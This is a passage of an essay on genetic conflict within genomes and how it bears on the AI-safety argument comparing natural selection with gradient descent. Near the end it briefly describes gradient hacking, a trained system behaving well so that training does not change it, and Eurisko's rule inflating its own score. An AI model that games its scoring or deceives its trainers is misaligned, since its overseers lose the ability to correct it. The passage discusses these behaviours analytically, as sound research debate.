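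Drive can be detected only in someone who has one copy of the driver and one ordinary copy. If a driver sat on 1% of chromosomes, a random sample of 25 men would include no such person about 61% of the time. At 5% of chromosomes, that chance falls to about 8%. Five of the 25 men studied had known reproductive problems. The other twenty came from a sperm bank and were presumably fertile, which could make drivers that reduce male fertility harder to find.

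Carioscia and colleagues also excluded repetitive DNA, including the regions around centromeres, because errors there can look like drive. They removed about 30% of the variable sites in all. Most drivers outside these regions should still have shown up, since long stretches of chromosome travel together into each sperm. In 2,200 simulations of a driver that reached 99% of sperm, the method found it every time, even though it had usually discarded the driver's own site. The survey did not test the sex chromosomes, which carry most of the known drivers in flies.

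Counting sperm does not reveal some forms of drive. In mice, the *t* haplotype impairs the swimming of rival sperm without killing them, so sequencing all of a male's sperm would show *t* in close to 50% of them even though it reaches about 90% of his offspring. The survey would miss a human driver of this kind. *Genetically-biased fertilization in APOBEC1 complementation factor (A1cf) mutant mice* concerns another bias that arises only when sperm and egg meet. A survey of sperm also cannot detect drive in female meiosis, which includes the human example that Presgraves and colleagues give, fused chromosomes.

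*Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans* calls it surprising that geneticists have not definitively identified a segregation distorter in humans, given how widespread distorters are in other species. Mice have two gene families, *Slx* and *Sly*, that skew the sex ratio when their copy numbers are mismatched, and humans have similar families. Large controlled crosses usually reveal distorters in other species, but geneticists cannot carry them out in people.

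The known drivers are mostly active and conspicuous, which makes drive look rarer and the typical driver look more harmful than they are. Crosses between populations can reveal some hidden drivers. In *Meiotic drive against chromosome fusions in butterfly hybrids*, geneticists crossed Swedish and Catalan butterflies of one species and sequenced the second-generation offspring in pools. Where the Swedish population had newly fused chromosomes, the unfused versions were more common among the offspring than expected under fair inheritance. The statistical evidence was modest (p-values of about 0.028 and 0.024 in two kinds of cross), but nearly all the relevant chromosomes deviated in the same direction.

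Even a complete list of drivers would not show how far they displace organisms from a single objective, because their effects on their hosts vary. *A toxin-antidote selfish element increases fitness of its host* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports a selfish element in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* that benefits the animal carrying it. In other cases the harm depends on how the species lives. *The Ecological Theatre of Selfish Elements* (Schenkel, Patten and Ågren) examines elements that kill offspring or sperm without a copy of the element. These deaths normally limit the element's spread, but the limit can be weakened by mating systems, population structure or, for example, parents' ability to replace lost offspring. The same element may therefore be held back in one population and spread in another.

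Biologists also disagree about what counts as internal conflict. *Considering internal conflict in the face of natural product biosynthesis* notes that the term has no clear general definition. Gardner and Ubeda define it for genes, but their definition counts any difference between optima, even one too small to affect how the body develops. Under that definition, conflict could be nearly universal and still barely displace organisms from a single objective.

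For the same reason, the proportion of loci with fair inheritance is a poor guide to how much drivers harm the organism. A genome could follow Mendel's first law at 99.99% of its loci and still carry a driver at one of the others that reduces the organism's offspring by 30%. A locus with fair inheritance can also carry a harmful driver, because a driver that has reached fixation can still do harm even though it no longer biases inheritance.

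The existing evidence is therefore compatible with small displacement in most traits but does not establish it. Scott and West infer small displacement from the success of models that assume individuals maximise their fitness. In humans, the sperm survey makes it unlikely that strong, common drive on the autosomes is a major source of harm, at least where drivers act before the sperm mature. The survey has no bearing on conflict between matrigenes and patrigenes, which occurs even when inheritance is perfectly fair.

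### What would settle the question

Researchers have yet to measure how much reproduction organisms lose to conflict in species and traits chosen without knowing whether conflict affected them. To find the drivers, they would need to cross distant populations of each species and sample many eggs, sperm and surviving offspring. Comparing the three samples would show whether a transmission bias arose in meiosis, at fertilisation or through later deaths.

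Geneticists would then have to measure how much each driver reduces reproduction. They could breed otherwise similar animals with the driver and its suppressor, with the driver alone, and with neither, and count their lifetime offspring under natural feeding and mating conditions. Comparing animals that have both with animals that have neither would show how much the conflict now reduces reproduction, including any harm from suppression itself. Comparing animals that have both with animals that have only the driver would show how much harm the suppressor prevents.

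Imprinted traits need a different experiment. Researchers could alter the output of a growth gene such as *Igf2* in small steps, then count how many young the offspring later produces and how many more its mother raises. Combined with relatedness measured in the wild population, those counts would give the optimum for matrigenes, for patrigenes and for the individual, and would show where normal animals fall among them. Researchers would also have to check whether the conflict damages other traits.

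If losses in such a sample were usually well below 1%, Leigh's majority would have prevailed in practice, even if the crosses revealed many drivers. If ordinary species lost 5 or 10%, inclusive fitness might still predict many of their traits, but conflict would be a major reason they fell short of maximising it.

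## The AI-safety argument from evolution and the objection that there was no single target

Conflict between genes might reduce an ordinary animal's reproduction by 5 or 10%, but a healthy human adult who decides never to have children gives up far more. In the argument from evolution, writers on AI safety treat such decisions as evidence about how trained machines will behave.

### The argument, premise by premise

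Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, often billions of them. To train a network, developers choose a loss function, a formula that scores how far the network's output is from what they want. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent.

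Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compared gradient descent with natural selection in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). His argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection optimised human ancestors for inclusive fitness, a "very exact, very simple loss function".
2. Humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive fitness.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the relevant way, because both shape a mind by its outward results and neither writes a goal into it.
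4. Developers who train an AI system hard on an exact loss function should therefore not expect it to go on pursuing that function when its circumstances change.

Yudkowsky thinks human behaviour diverged from inclusive fitness late, because of contraception and other new technology rather than farming. This technology arrived in one burst, too fast for selection to respond. He expects a rapid gain in an AI system's abilities to invalidate many of its developers' assumptions at once in the same way.

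He also explains why abilities should survive such a change better than goals do. A creature with false beliefs makes wrong predictions and suffers for them, so selection and training both favour accurate beliefs. But neither penalises a goal that matches the intended one in every training case, however much the two differ elsewhere. Humans therefore became able to reach the Moon without coming to want inclusive fitness, although selection had optimised their ancestors "very strictly around this one thing and nothing else".

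In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares, also of MIRI, hoped nobody would dispute that humans regularly trade inclusive fitness off against other values. He thought there was more room to argue about whether the future would go badly if an AI system valued goodness only in the way humans value inclusive fitness.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. One page of the supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, gives squirrels and human taste as examples. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winters long before their brains could plan for survival and reproduction, so selection produced a compulsion to hoard nuts. Similarly, human genes could link pleasure to sweetness far more easily than to a concept of nutrition. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the resulting mixture of urges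 "makes a mockery of the single, unified objective" of passing on genes. They add in a footnote that natural selection is not a particularly simple or unified process, but they use this point to explain why knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat, not to qualify their claim about the objective.

Soares repeated the food example on the podcast Clearer Thinking after the book came out. He said that a small difference between what people pursued and what had served them in the ancestral environment became large once they could make fast food.

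### Sotala's objection

Kaj Sotala (2023) denies the first premise in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He gives the example of a breeder who likes pale moths and starts with 100, in which 60% of the gene copies at a colour locus are the pale allele and the rest are the dark one. The breeder uses all the moths with two pale copies, three-quarters of those with one and half of those with none. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, a pale copy leaves 45 copies on average and a dark copy leaves 32.5, so the pale allele rises to 67.5%.

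In Sotala's example, a breeder selects moths for paleness, which gives the pale allele the higher fitness. Sotala says the breeder was optimising for paleness and finds it odd to say he was optimising for fitness, since the fitness figures measure how strongly he favoured pale moths. The arithmetic is the same when birds do the selecting by eating the moths they can see. Sotala concludes that natural selection also optimises for particular traits, and that these traits keep changing. Selection on peppered moths switched from favouring pale wings to favouring dark ones when soot blackened English cities, and it switched back when the air cleared.

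Selection can also switch between favouring and opposing a trait without any outside change. Sotala takes an example from a textbook, in which some bacteria make a toxin that kills their competitors and an antidote that protects them from it. While these bacteria are rare, the benefit of killing competitors outweighs the energy spent on making both. Once they have taken over, every survivor is immune, so making the toxin wastes energy and bacteria that make only the antidote outgrow the rest. Once the toxin is gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, and bacteria that make neither take over. These have no protection, so a strain that makes both can invade, and the cycle starts again.

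Sotala concludes that we should expect evolved minds to pursue the particular things that selection favoured, rather than inclusive fitness. Most people do care about their children, for example, and many feel sexual jealousy. He therefore reverses the lesson for AI, arguing that a trained system should be more likely than an evolved one to keep doing what its makers selected it for, because developers who train a network to classify pictures do not keep changing what counts as success.

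In the discussion below his post, Sotala distinguished a weak form of the argument from a strong one. He accepts the weak form, which is that behaviour that evolved because it increased fitness can persist after its effects on fitness have changed, so an AI system that pursues a goal in training may not pursue it elsewhere. The strong form is that humans have departed completely from what selection optimised them for, which gives strong reason to expect an AI system to depart almost unrecognisably from its training goal. He says the strong form requires evolution to "consistently and predominantly optimize for a single coherent thing". Otherwise, human behaviour might equally be evidence that selection never had a single target.

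This objection concerns selection that changes over time, whereas intragenomic conflict occurs between genes in the same body at the same time. Sotala's post does not discuss selfish genes, meiotic drive or imprinting. In the comments, one reader pointed out that gene drives engineered with CRISPR can spread quickly while seriously harming inclusive fitness. Another agreed, but doubted that repeated mutation would ever produce a gene drive. However, *SD* and the *t* haplotype are natural examples.

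The bacteria in Sotala's example differ from the spore killers of fungi, although both make a poison and an antidote. A spore killer destroys spores from the same parent that lack its gene, whereas the bacterial toxin kills other bacteria. If the toxin and antidote genes are on the bacterium's main chromosome, each daughter cell inherits them along with every other gene there. All those genes gain when making the toxin benefits the bacterium and lose when it does not, so the repeated reversals of selection in this example involve no conflict inside the bacterium.

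### Whether the inference needs a single target

The AI researcher Leo Gao agreed with most of Sotala's account of evolution but denied that it undermines the argument. He argues that the ancestral environment selected for drives that reliably led to survival and reproduction, and that people still have those drives, but in a modern environment they lead to other outcomes. Gao considers this inference, Sotala's weak form, sufficient for the conclusion about AI. The inference does not depend on whether the original process had one goal or several, or on whether its goals changed.

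Gao adds that some drives leave people to reason out what to do. The urge to breathe largely specifies the action, but curiosity, altruism and fear of death do not. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people learned how infection works and eradicated smallpox by methods unlike any their ancestors had tried, though their motives were the same. Behaviour can therefore change abruptly while drives stay the same.

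Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood the wish to end a disease, and might have cheered. He thought an AI system's makers would generally be happy if its drives carried over to new situations in that way.

Sotala and Gao disagree partly because they count different things as a departure. Sotala compares modern people's motives with their ancestors' and finds them recognisable, while Gao compares the effects of those motives on reproduction and finds a large change. Gao's comparison seems more relevant to AI because developers usually reward behaviour for its results. A system that kept its trained drives after they had stopped producing those results would still have failed its developers.

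The two also disagree about whether changing selection makes evolution unlike training. Gao's example is AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself. A tactic might win against weak early versions and lose once later versions had learned to answer it. Sotala thinks the bacteria are more like a program that its trainers reward first for winning and then for losing. Gao's argument is stronger, because the bacteria that become more common at each stage are the ones that leave more descendants, and only the best way of doing so reverses. For the same reason, Gao rejects the comparison with the moth breeder. A breeder can choose a colour and then breed moths of that colour, but in the wild the surroundings determine which colour helps moths survive.

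A related dispute concerns how far people have departed from reproduction. Sotala says that limiting family size is much older than modern contraception. Among the Ache, a foraging people of Paraguay, parents disposed of roughly one child in five, and in a study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers generally have fewer children than farmers, whose children can work. In a 2022 survey, only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted them. Sotala infers that people have always weighed having children against other things, and still do so in the same way.

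The essayist Gwern Branwen answered that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because by then the mother has already gone through the dangers and physical strain of pregnancy. He also pointed to sperm donors, a few of whom have fathered hundreds of children with little effort. Almost no one tries to do this, even though anyone can work out that it would spread his genes. Sotala replied that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment, so selection could not have favoured using them. That explains the behaviour, but it also concedes the weak form of the argument, because it accepts that drives that evolved without sperm banks do not lead men to use them.

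### Whether any genes gain from the shortfall

Intragenomic conflict might support Sotala's conclusion in a way he did not consider. If an animal's genes have different optima, the animal cannot reach them all. Its failure to maximise inclusive fitness would then be weak evidence about what happens when an optimising process has a single target. But conflict can explain a particular shortfall only if some of the animal's genes benefit from that shortfall.

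Some genes did gain in many of the cases described earlier. A driving X chromosome reaches more offspring when the male fly carrying it fathers almost nothing but daughters. A plant's mitochondrial genes reach more offspring when the plant stops making pollen and makes more seeds instead.

Voluntary childlessness is different because it does not increase the direct transmission of any of a person's genes. If a woman has two children, each autosomal or X-linked gene she inherited from either parent leaves an average of one copy, and each mitochondrial gene passes to both children. If she has none, all of these figures fall to zero. If a man has one son and one daughter, each autosomal gene he inherited from either parent leaves an average of one copy, his X-linked genes pass to the daughter, and his Y-linked genes pass to the son. Childlessness prevents all of this transmission but does not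 affect his mitochondrial genes, which his children would not inherit anyway.

These losses could turn into gains if staying childless let a person help relatives have more children. The table assumes that all the help goes to a full sister, that the childless person would otherwise have had two children, and that each family has equal numbers of sons and daughters. It gives the number of extra children the sister would need to have before each kind of gene gained overall.

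| Genes | In a childless woman | In a childless man |
|---|---|---|
| Autosomal | More than 4 | More than 4 |
| X-linked | More than about 2.7 | More than 4 |
| Mitochondrial | More than 2 | Any increase |
| Y-linked | None present | No increase is enough |

The autosomal figure follows from Hamilton's rule, since each niece or nephew is worth a quarter of a copy. Full sisters are more closely related through X-linked genes than through autosomal ones, because both inherit their father's only X. An X-linked gene in one sister therefore has a three-quarters chance of being in the other, so each of the other sister's children is worth three-eighths of a copy. Full sisters also share their mitochondrial genes, which a woman passes to all her children.

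Genes in the same person can therefore conflict. If a woman's childlessness allowed her sister to have three more children, selection on her X-linked and mitochondrial genes would favour childlessness, while selection on her autosomal genes would oppose it.

However, the gains to relatives would have to be very large. For a woman's autosomal genes to benefit, her sister would need to have more than two extra children for every one she gave up herself. If that were common, childlessness would raise the total number of births. Even for her mitochondrial genes to benefit, the total could not fall. But birth rates are falling (see *A lot of people want kids*, another page of the book's supplement). Some childless people may still help their relatives a great deal, but such help is unlikely to explain childlessness in general.

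A man's mitochondrial genes are the exception, because his children do not inherit them. Selection would not act against a mitochondrial variant that made men less inclined to have children, and would favour it if those men helped their sisters reproduce even slightly more. But selection on a man's other genes would favour suppressing the variant's effect, and the variant would not explain why women also choose to have no children.

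A meiotic driver could not easily cause childlessness either, because it is passed on only through its carriers' offspring. A driver that left every carrier childless could not meet Scott and West's condition for spreading, however strongly it drove. A driver can persist even if it sterilizes individuals with two copies, but most of its carriers must still reproduce.

The other examples in the debate give the same result. If donating sperm takes a man little effort, it benefits his autosomal, X-linked and Y-linked genes and does not harm his other genes, so conflict among his genes cannot explain why so few men donate. Appetite is less clear, because matrigenes and patrigenes may well have different optima for how much a baby demands from its mother. But an adult whose diet makes it harder to find a mate and have children, as in the supplement's example, passes on fewer copies of both kinds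 of gene.

*A lot of people want kids* describes an extreme case, a harmless treatment that would replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and prevent every illness. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would eventually accept it, which suggests that parents want children rather than copies of their genes. If so, parents would be choosing an outcome that is bad for every gene in the child, including the mitochondrial ones.

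A rapid change in the environment explains childlessness better than conflict within the genome does. In a comment on Soares's 2022 post, Shoshannah Tekofsky argued that sexual desire used to be a good stand-in for a desire for offspring, and that birth control separated sex from reproduction too recently for selection to have caught up. If environments stayed the same for a few generations, people would increasingly descend from those who wanted children for their own sake. This prediction could help distinguish the two explanations. If childlessness results from a new environment, selection on nearly the whole genome should favour a stronger wish for children, and childlessness should become less common wherever that wish is heritable and the environment is stable. If it results from conflict, selection on the genes that benefit from childlessness would oppose this change.

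Intragenomic conflict counts against Yudkowsky's claim that selection optimised human ancestors around one thing and nothing else. Selection on different parts of the genome can favour different rates of growth or different amounts of help for relatives. But the AI-safety argument relies mostly on the example of people having no children, and nearly all parts of the genome leave fewer copies when that happens, even though their objectives differ in other ways.

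### Whether the comparison carries over to training

In ordinary training, a single loss updates all the parameters. If *L* is the loss and *θ* is any one parameter, gradient descent changes that parameter by

−η × ∂*L*/∂*θ*,

where ∂*L*/∂*θ* is the rate at which the loss rises as the parameter increases, and η sets the size of the step. The same *L* appears in the update for every parameter. Genes in one body, by contrast, can differ in their relatedness to the individuals a trait affects. A parameter has no relatives and leaves no copies, and cannot benefit by displacing another parameter from the next generation. Training therefore has no direct equivalent of the conflict between an X chromosome and the autosomes.

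Conflict between genes does not explain childlessness, so its absence from training is little reason to expect a better result. A developer who expects training to go better because it has one target, whereas evolution had many, is assuming that having many targets caused evolution's failure.

Training can still have conflicting aims. One example in a batch may favour raising a parameter while another favours lowering it, and the update follows the average. One of Sotala's commenters argued that, at the finest scale, gradient descent reduces only the loss on the current batch, much as selection favours whatever spreads in the current environment. If so, training is less constant than Sotala suggests, although batches drawn from a fixed dataset still share a common average. Developers may also reward several things that conflict, but that conflict is between their goals rather than between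 parts of the network. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that developers train models both to guide distressed users back towards reality and to be enjoyable to talk to, and that the second aim can lead a model to endorse a user's delusions.

The same critique argues that training is more like dog breeding than natural selection. Breeders choose the conditions and decide which animals reproduce, and many of their breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should give developers finer control, because it adjusts each parameter on each example without needing a useful mutation to arise first. But the critique concedes that a superintelligent dog might prefer a world full of ideal owners to one full of actual humans.

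Quintin Pope, commenting on Soares's post, gave a different reason to distrust the analogy. Evolution acts on genes, which shape how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and the brain then forms its values during a single lifetime. Ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not favour brains that came to value it. Pope compares this to steering a plane to a particular airport by adjusting only the shape of its fuselage before take-off. Gradient descent acts on the thinking itself, and an AI system will probably have a concept of human values during its training. James Payor replied that gradient descent does not work on a separate module of values either. Like evolution, it keeps whatever small changes improve the results, regardless of how they do so.

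Pope's explanation challenges the argument from evolution more seriously than intragenomic conflict does. It would account for the human shortfall even if every gene had the same objective, and it identifies a feature of evolution that much of AI training lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of the contrast in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. They write that everything selection built had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA, while gradient descent can learn more from a thousand batches of text than selection encodes in a thousand generations. But they conclude, pessimistically, that the small genome made real friendliness a simple way for humans to appear friendly, whereas gradient descent has room to store a vast number of ways to appear friendly without it.

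Something like meiotic drive could still arise in training if part of a network persisted without helping to reduce the loss. Developers sometimes hold some parameters fixed while training the others, and gradient descent cannot remove a harmful pattern from the fixed part. A pattern might also persist if every small change to it increased the loss, even though a large change would reduce it. More speculatively, a whole system that understood its training might behave well to avoid being changed, which AI-safety writers call gradient hacking. This last case is more like an organism resisting selection than like one gene exploiting the others.

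Genomes also have a safeguard, recombination, that has no direct counterpart in gradient descent. It gives a gene new partners each generation, so the genes that spread are mostly those that work well in many different bodies. It also tends to separate a driver from the linked genes that protect it. A network's parameters keep the same partners throughout training. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step, makes parts of a network less dependent on one another but does not reshuffle them into new networks. Without recombination, a group of parameters that worked against the rest of the network could stay together, but unlike a driver, it would not multiply by working against it.

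Parts of a program can exploit one another when each part has its own score. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that invented rules of thumb and rated each by the value of the discoveries it contributed to. One rule got a very high rating by listing itself as a discoverer of what other rules had found. Eurisko scored rules individually, much as selection favors individual genes that are transmitted more often, whereas ordinary neural network training scores the whole network with a single loss.

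## Whether many gene-level objectives still make one simple target

Natural selection may resemble Eurisko, which gave every rule its own score but calculated all the scores in the same way. When Yudkowsky described inclusive fitness as a very exact, very simple loss function, he treated evolution's target as a single quantity that takes few words to state. A target can have either property without the other. In chess, "checkmate the other king" states both players' objective, but no position is best for both. A company's annual profit is a single number, but the accounting rules that define it fill volumes.

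### One formula for five kinds of gene

Suppose a male can help a half-sibling who shares his mother but not his father. A gene's relatedness to this half-sibling is the chance that the gene came from his mother, multiplied by the chance that she passed the same copy to the half-sibling. The last column of the table shows how many extra offspring the half-sibling must have, for each one the male gives up, before selection on that gene favours helping.

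| Gene in the male | Chance it came from his mother | Chance she passed on the same copy | Relatedness | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autosomal gene | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | More than 4 |
| Matrigene | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | More than 2 |
| Patrigene | 0 | – | 0 | No gain is enough |
| X-linked gene | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | More than 2 |
| Y-linked gene | 0 | – | 0 | No gain is enough |

The multiplication is a shortcut for a more general formula. For genes that do not copy themselves to other loci, Gardner and Ubeda usually define relatedness to another individual *j* as

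*r* = (*v*ⱼ × *p*ⱼ)/(*v*₀ × *p*₀).

Here *p*ⱼ is the chance that a gene drawn at random from the same locus in *j* is a copy by descent, and *v*ⱼ is the reproductive value of *j*'s genes at that locus. The denominator contains the same quantities for the gene's own carrier. A half-sister has two X chromosomes, so a randomly drawn copy matches the male's with probability 1/4. A half-brother's only X matches with probability 1/2. But her two copies have twice the reproductive value of his one, so relatedness is 1/2 in both cases.

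There is a good case that the target remains simple. The rule is to maximise the sum of effects on reproduction, each weighted by relatedness, and a label for how the gene is inherited determines the weights. The table needs five labels, and mitochondrial genes add a sixth. Three bits can distinguish six labels, although the length of any description depends on the language used to write it.

Some genes need longer labels. A meiotic driver's label has to include the share of offspring that the driver reaches. A green-beard gene's label has to include how likely the carrier's neighbours are to have the beard, and whether the gene's effects can depend on seeing a beard. The rule stays the same, so intragenomic conflict adds little to the length of the target, provided the target belongs to a gene.

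### Ranking the animal's options

A loss function assigns one number to each output of a neural network, so a developer can compare any two outputs. The formula above gives a separate number for each kind of gene. If helping means the male has one fewer offspring and his half-sibling has three more, the total is −0.25 for an ordinary autosomal gene, +0.5 for a matrigene or an X-linked gene, and −1 for a patrigene or a Y-linked gene. These totals rank helping above or below not helping for each kind of gene, but they don't give a single ranking for the male as a whole.

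Some comparisons need no rule for combining the totals. If the half-sibling would gain only 1.5 offspring, all five totals in the table are negative, so not helping is better by every measure. Childlessness that brings no large benefit to relatives is also worse by every measure, except for a man's mitochondrial genes. The main example in the argument from evolution therefore needs almost no such rule. A rule matters only where the totals differ in sign, but without one the organism's target is incomplete.

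One candidate rule is to follow the interest of the majority of genes, which Fromhage and Jennions measure with their reference gene. Most of the male's genes are unimprinted and autosomal, so this rule uses a relatedness of 1/4 and ranks not helping above helping when the half-sibling would gain three. The rule is also short, since it adds only an instruction to use the label that covers the most loci.

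Biologists normally ask what kind of gene will spread. Fromhage and Jennions justify the majority rule by also requiring that later selection not eliminate the gene's effect on the body. The rule is therefore partly a prediction about later selection. Where that prediction is wrong, the rule still ranks the options, but selection does not move the animal towards the highest-ranked one.

A second candidate is to average the totals, which works for matrigenes and patrigenes but requires choosing a weight for the X chromosome. If 5% of loci are X-linked and the rest are ordinary autosomal loci, counting each locus once gives an average relatedness of about 0.263, so the half-sibling would have to gain more than 3.81 offspring. But a male has two copies of each autosomal gene and only one of each X-linked gene, so counting each gene copy instead gives an average of about 0.256 and a threshold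 of 3.90.

Mitochondrial genes create a worse problem for averages. If a mitochondrial gene has effects only in males, its reproductive value in its carrier is zero because he does not pass it on, so the formula divides by zero. Selection on this gene favours any benefit to his maternal half-sisters, however much it reduces his own reproduction. The gene would entirely determine any average that gave it weight. A biologist could measure its gains on another scale, but the formula does not supply one.

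The third candidate is the outcome of the conflict between the genes. In Kennedy and Higginson's model of pregnancy, describing this target would require specifying the order in which genes act, the danger of escalation and how much of the damage the next offspring can recover. If a trait never settles, as in Rautiala and Gardner's simulations, it has no final value to describe.

Defining an organism's objective as whatever trait evolves also means that no organism can miss it, so the second premise of the argument from evolution is false by definition.

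In real animals, the choice between majority and average makes little difference. Even if 1% of loci were imprinted and all of them were active only when inherited from the mother, the fetus's best share in the pregnancy model would be about 0.798 under the averaging rule and 0.80 under the majority rule. The majority rule is better because it doesn't require choosing weights. It gives the organism a single, short target, provided that selection on the majority usually prevails.

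### Relative frequency or abundance

All these rules assume that a gene succeeds when selection increases its share of the population. Writers on the forum LessWrong disputed whether this is the right measure. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) took evolution's objective to be something like the number of copies of the genes that define a species. By that measure, he wrote, humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. He concluded that human intelligence is a case of successful alignment, and that failure would have meant a species becoming too intelligent to reproduce and dying out.

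A contributor called TekhneMakre objected that evolution promotes genes that increase their share of the gene pool. People could increase the share of their own genes far more than they do, and many know it. Cannell replied that individual failures are normal in any species and that only the fate of the species matters. He also thought the exact definition of evolution's objective made no difference, since humans have succeeded by any reasonable definition.

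TekhneMakre used two imaginary genes to separate the measures. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of A slightly reduces everyone's reproduction. Gene B has the opposite effects. Suppose, for example, that each organism has one copy of each gene, that carriers of A have 5% more offspring than non-carriers, and that the shared harm grows with A's frequency, reaching 20% once everyone has it. A rises from 1% to 99% of the population in about 190 generations, and average reproduction ends at 1.05 × 0.80, or 84% of its original level. If B reduced its carriers' offspring by 5% but gave everyone 20% more offspring once the whole population had it, that population would reproduce at 114% of the original level. B would still disappear, because carriers have fewer offspring than non-carriers at every frequency.

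TekhneMakre added that the example depends on a fixed limit on population size, and that selection comes closer to favouring total gene count while a species is still growing. TekhneMakre concedes too much here, because carriers of A have 1.05 times as many offspring as their neighbours whether the population is growing or shrinking, so A spreads in either case.

Inclusive fitness gives the same answer. Relatedness to a random member of the population is zero, so neither B's benefit to the whole species nor A's harm to it changes their own inclusive fitness. So anyone who says that selection optimised humans for inclusive fitness is already using the relative measure.

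Gene drives can make the two measures diverge in a real organism. *9.5 A gene drive that reduces fitness*, part of an online course text, describes a drive that Kyros Kyrou, Andrew Hammond and colleagues built for mosquitoes. The drive inserts itself into *doublesex*, a gene needed for sexual development, and females with two copies of the drive are completely infertile. With random mating, 1% of females would be infertile when the drive's frequency is 10%, and 81% when it is 90%. As the drive's share rises, the number of mosquitoes that can carry it may fall.

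One commenter on Cannell's post rejected relative frequency because of such cases. A gene that started in 1% of a population of a million, cut that population to ten, and was present in all ten would have a relative frequency of 100%, even though its carriers had fallen from 10,000 to 10. If the species then died out, the gene's relative frequency would be undefined. Another commenter answered that evolution does not try to avoid extinction, so extinction does not count as its failure. That is right about which genes spread, but it also means that a gene's relative frequency can rise in every generation without leading to any state that one could sensibly call a goal.

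In reply to the two-gene example, Cannell argued that gene A might fail in the long run by being too successful, and that this creates selection at larger scales for protection against such genes. He cited organisms' defences against transposable elements and retroviruses. But those defences can evolve without selection between species, since suppressors can spread within one population, as in Scott and West's model.

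Suppressors of this kind would not stop gene A. A's carriers have more offspring than their neighbours, so every fairly inherited gene in a carrier benefits, and a gene that silenced A would lose that benefit. The example contains no intragenomic conflict and resembles the Hawk–Dove game, in which Hawks spread while average reproduction falls. Leigh's parliament can suppress a driver that harms the other genes in its carrier, but not a gene that harms only strangers.

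*Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization*, a later post on the forum, asks whether selection follows relative fitness in general or only in sexual species. A reply points out that the original models of selection used absolute fitness, and that relative fitness is the same information on another scale when population size is constant. If one type has 2.1 offspring and another has 2.0, dividing both by the average does not change which one spreads.

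The reply adds that changes in population size make selection more complicated. Suppose one type has three offspring when the population is sparse and 0.9 when it is crowded, while another has two when it is sparse and 1.0 when it is crowded. The first type spreads in a sparse population and the second in a crowded one. The rule for which type spreads is the same in both cases, but the best type depends on population size.

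Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre came to think that evolution has no utility function, meaning a ranking of long-run futures, because it does not plan. A program that searches for faster chip designs selects strongly for speed but has no preferences about what happens to the chips. TekhneMakre therefore stopped describing humans as misaligned with evolution's goals and made the narrower claim that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce an agent that pursues another. Cannell still held that evolution optimises for fitness.

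TekhneMakre's revision fits the biology better. Inclusive fitness is a criterion that selection applies in each generation, and the example of genes A and B shows that meeting it repeatedly can make every member of a species worse off. The revised claim keeps the part of the argument from evolution that concerns AI, because developers also apply a criterion to each version of a system.

### Weighting the lineages

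Comparing species by Cannell's measure requires choosing how to weight them. By number of individuals, the most successful may be *Pelagibacter communis*, a marine bacterium with perhaps 10²⁸ cells, or about a billion billion for every living person. By mass, plants come first, chiefly trees. Weighting by energy flow would favour algae and grasses. One commenter on Cannell's post suggested total body mass and noted that cattle then rank above humans, because people breed them for food. Saying that evolution's target is "success" leaves out this choice of weights, which greatly changes which organisms rank highest.

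Humans exceed the other great apes in both number and total mass, so this objection leaves Cannell's comparison with apes intact, but it counts against treating human abundance as evolution's target. Another commenter raised a similar problem about what counts as a copy. The history of life so far fits a process that rewards only copies in DNA, and it fits equally well a process that also rewards copies in accurate computer simulations. A future in which people had replaced their bodies with software would be a failure under the first description and a success under the second.

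Relative frequency needs no weights between species because it compares alleles at one locus in one population. Those alleles compete for the same places, so one can increase its share only if others lose some of theirs. An allele on the X chromosome and an allele on an autosome do not compete in this way, and selection does not determine how much a gain for one counts against a loss for the other. Averaging the male's genes therefore required someone to choose a weight for his X.
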